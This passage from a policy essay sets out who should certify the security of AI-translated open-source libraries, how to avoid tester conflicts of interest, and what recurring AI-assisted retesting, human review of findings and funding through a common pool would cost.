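A tester could easily waste $20,000 on a badly designed search and still meet the standard, which is another reason to publish how many known flaws the same search can find.

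### Who certifies and who pays

Developers shouldn't certify their own libraries, and neither should the company whose AI translated them. A firm that sells security scanning has the opposite incentive, since it gains customers when it finds alarming flaws. It is probably safest to split the work. A public body such as AISI, which already tests what models can do, could decide which models belong to the strongest class. OpenSSF or a similar organization could set the rules and assign each library to one of several independent testing firms, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. A firm that had written fixes for a library, as Zellic did for uutils, couldn't perform the library's next test.

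Retesting could cost more than the rewrite. If the Great Refactor covered 1,000 libraries and each needed a $20,000 test three times a year, AI usage alone would cost $60 million a year. IFP budgets $1 million a year for outside testing and bug bounties, or $1,000 per library. Spending $20,000 per test on only the 50 most critical libraries and $1,000 per test on the other 950, still three times a year, would lower the cost of testing to just under $6 million a year.

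People would still have to check the findings. GitHub and Microsoft's pilot took about 14 working days per project. At that pace, checking the findings from 1,000 libraries tested three times a year would take 168 full-time researchers and cost about $52 million, using IFP's figures for salaries and benefits. This is probably an overestimate, because a library that has already passed once should produce far fewer findings, but checking could easily cost more than the AI.

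AI companies are the obvious source of free usage, because their new models make the old results expire. They could supply it before each release, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing's partners. Governments and the companies that use the libraries would then pay the researchers. The EU's act allows for voluntary security attestations of open-source software and envisages that manufacturers and public bodies could finance them. Any such money should go into a common fund, since a manufacturer that hired its own tester would want a favorable result.

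Bug bounties are a less dependable way to pay for retesting. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that backlogs have already forced curl to close its bounty program and HackerOne to close its Internet Bug Bounty. Bounty hunters also choose what to examine, whereas a scheduled test covers libraries that nobody finds interesting.

Retesting has to continue for as long as people use the library, long after IFP's non-profit closes. Three $1,000 tests a year for 20 years would cost $60,000 per library at today's prices, before paying anyone to check the findings. That is about 60% of IFP's planned average spending per library if there are 1,000 libraries, so the funder would need to set the money aside at the start.
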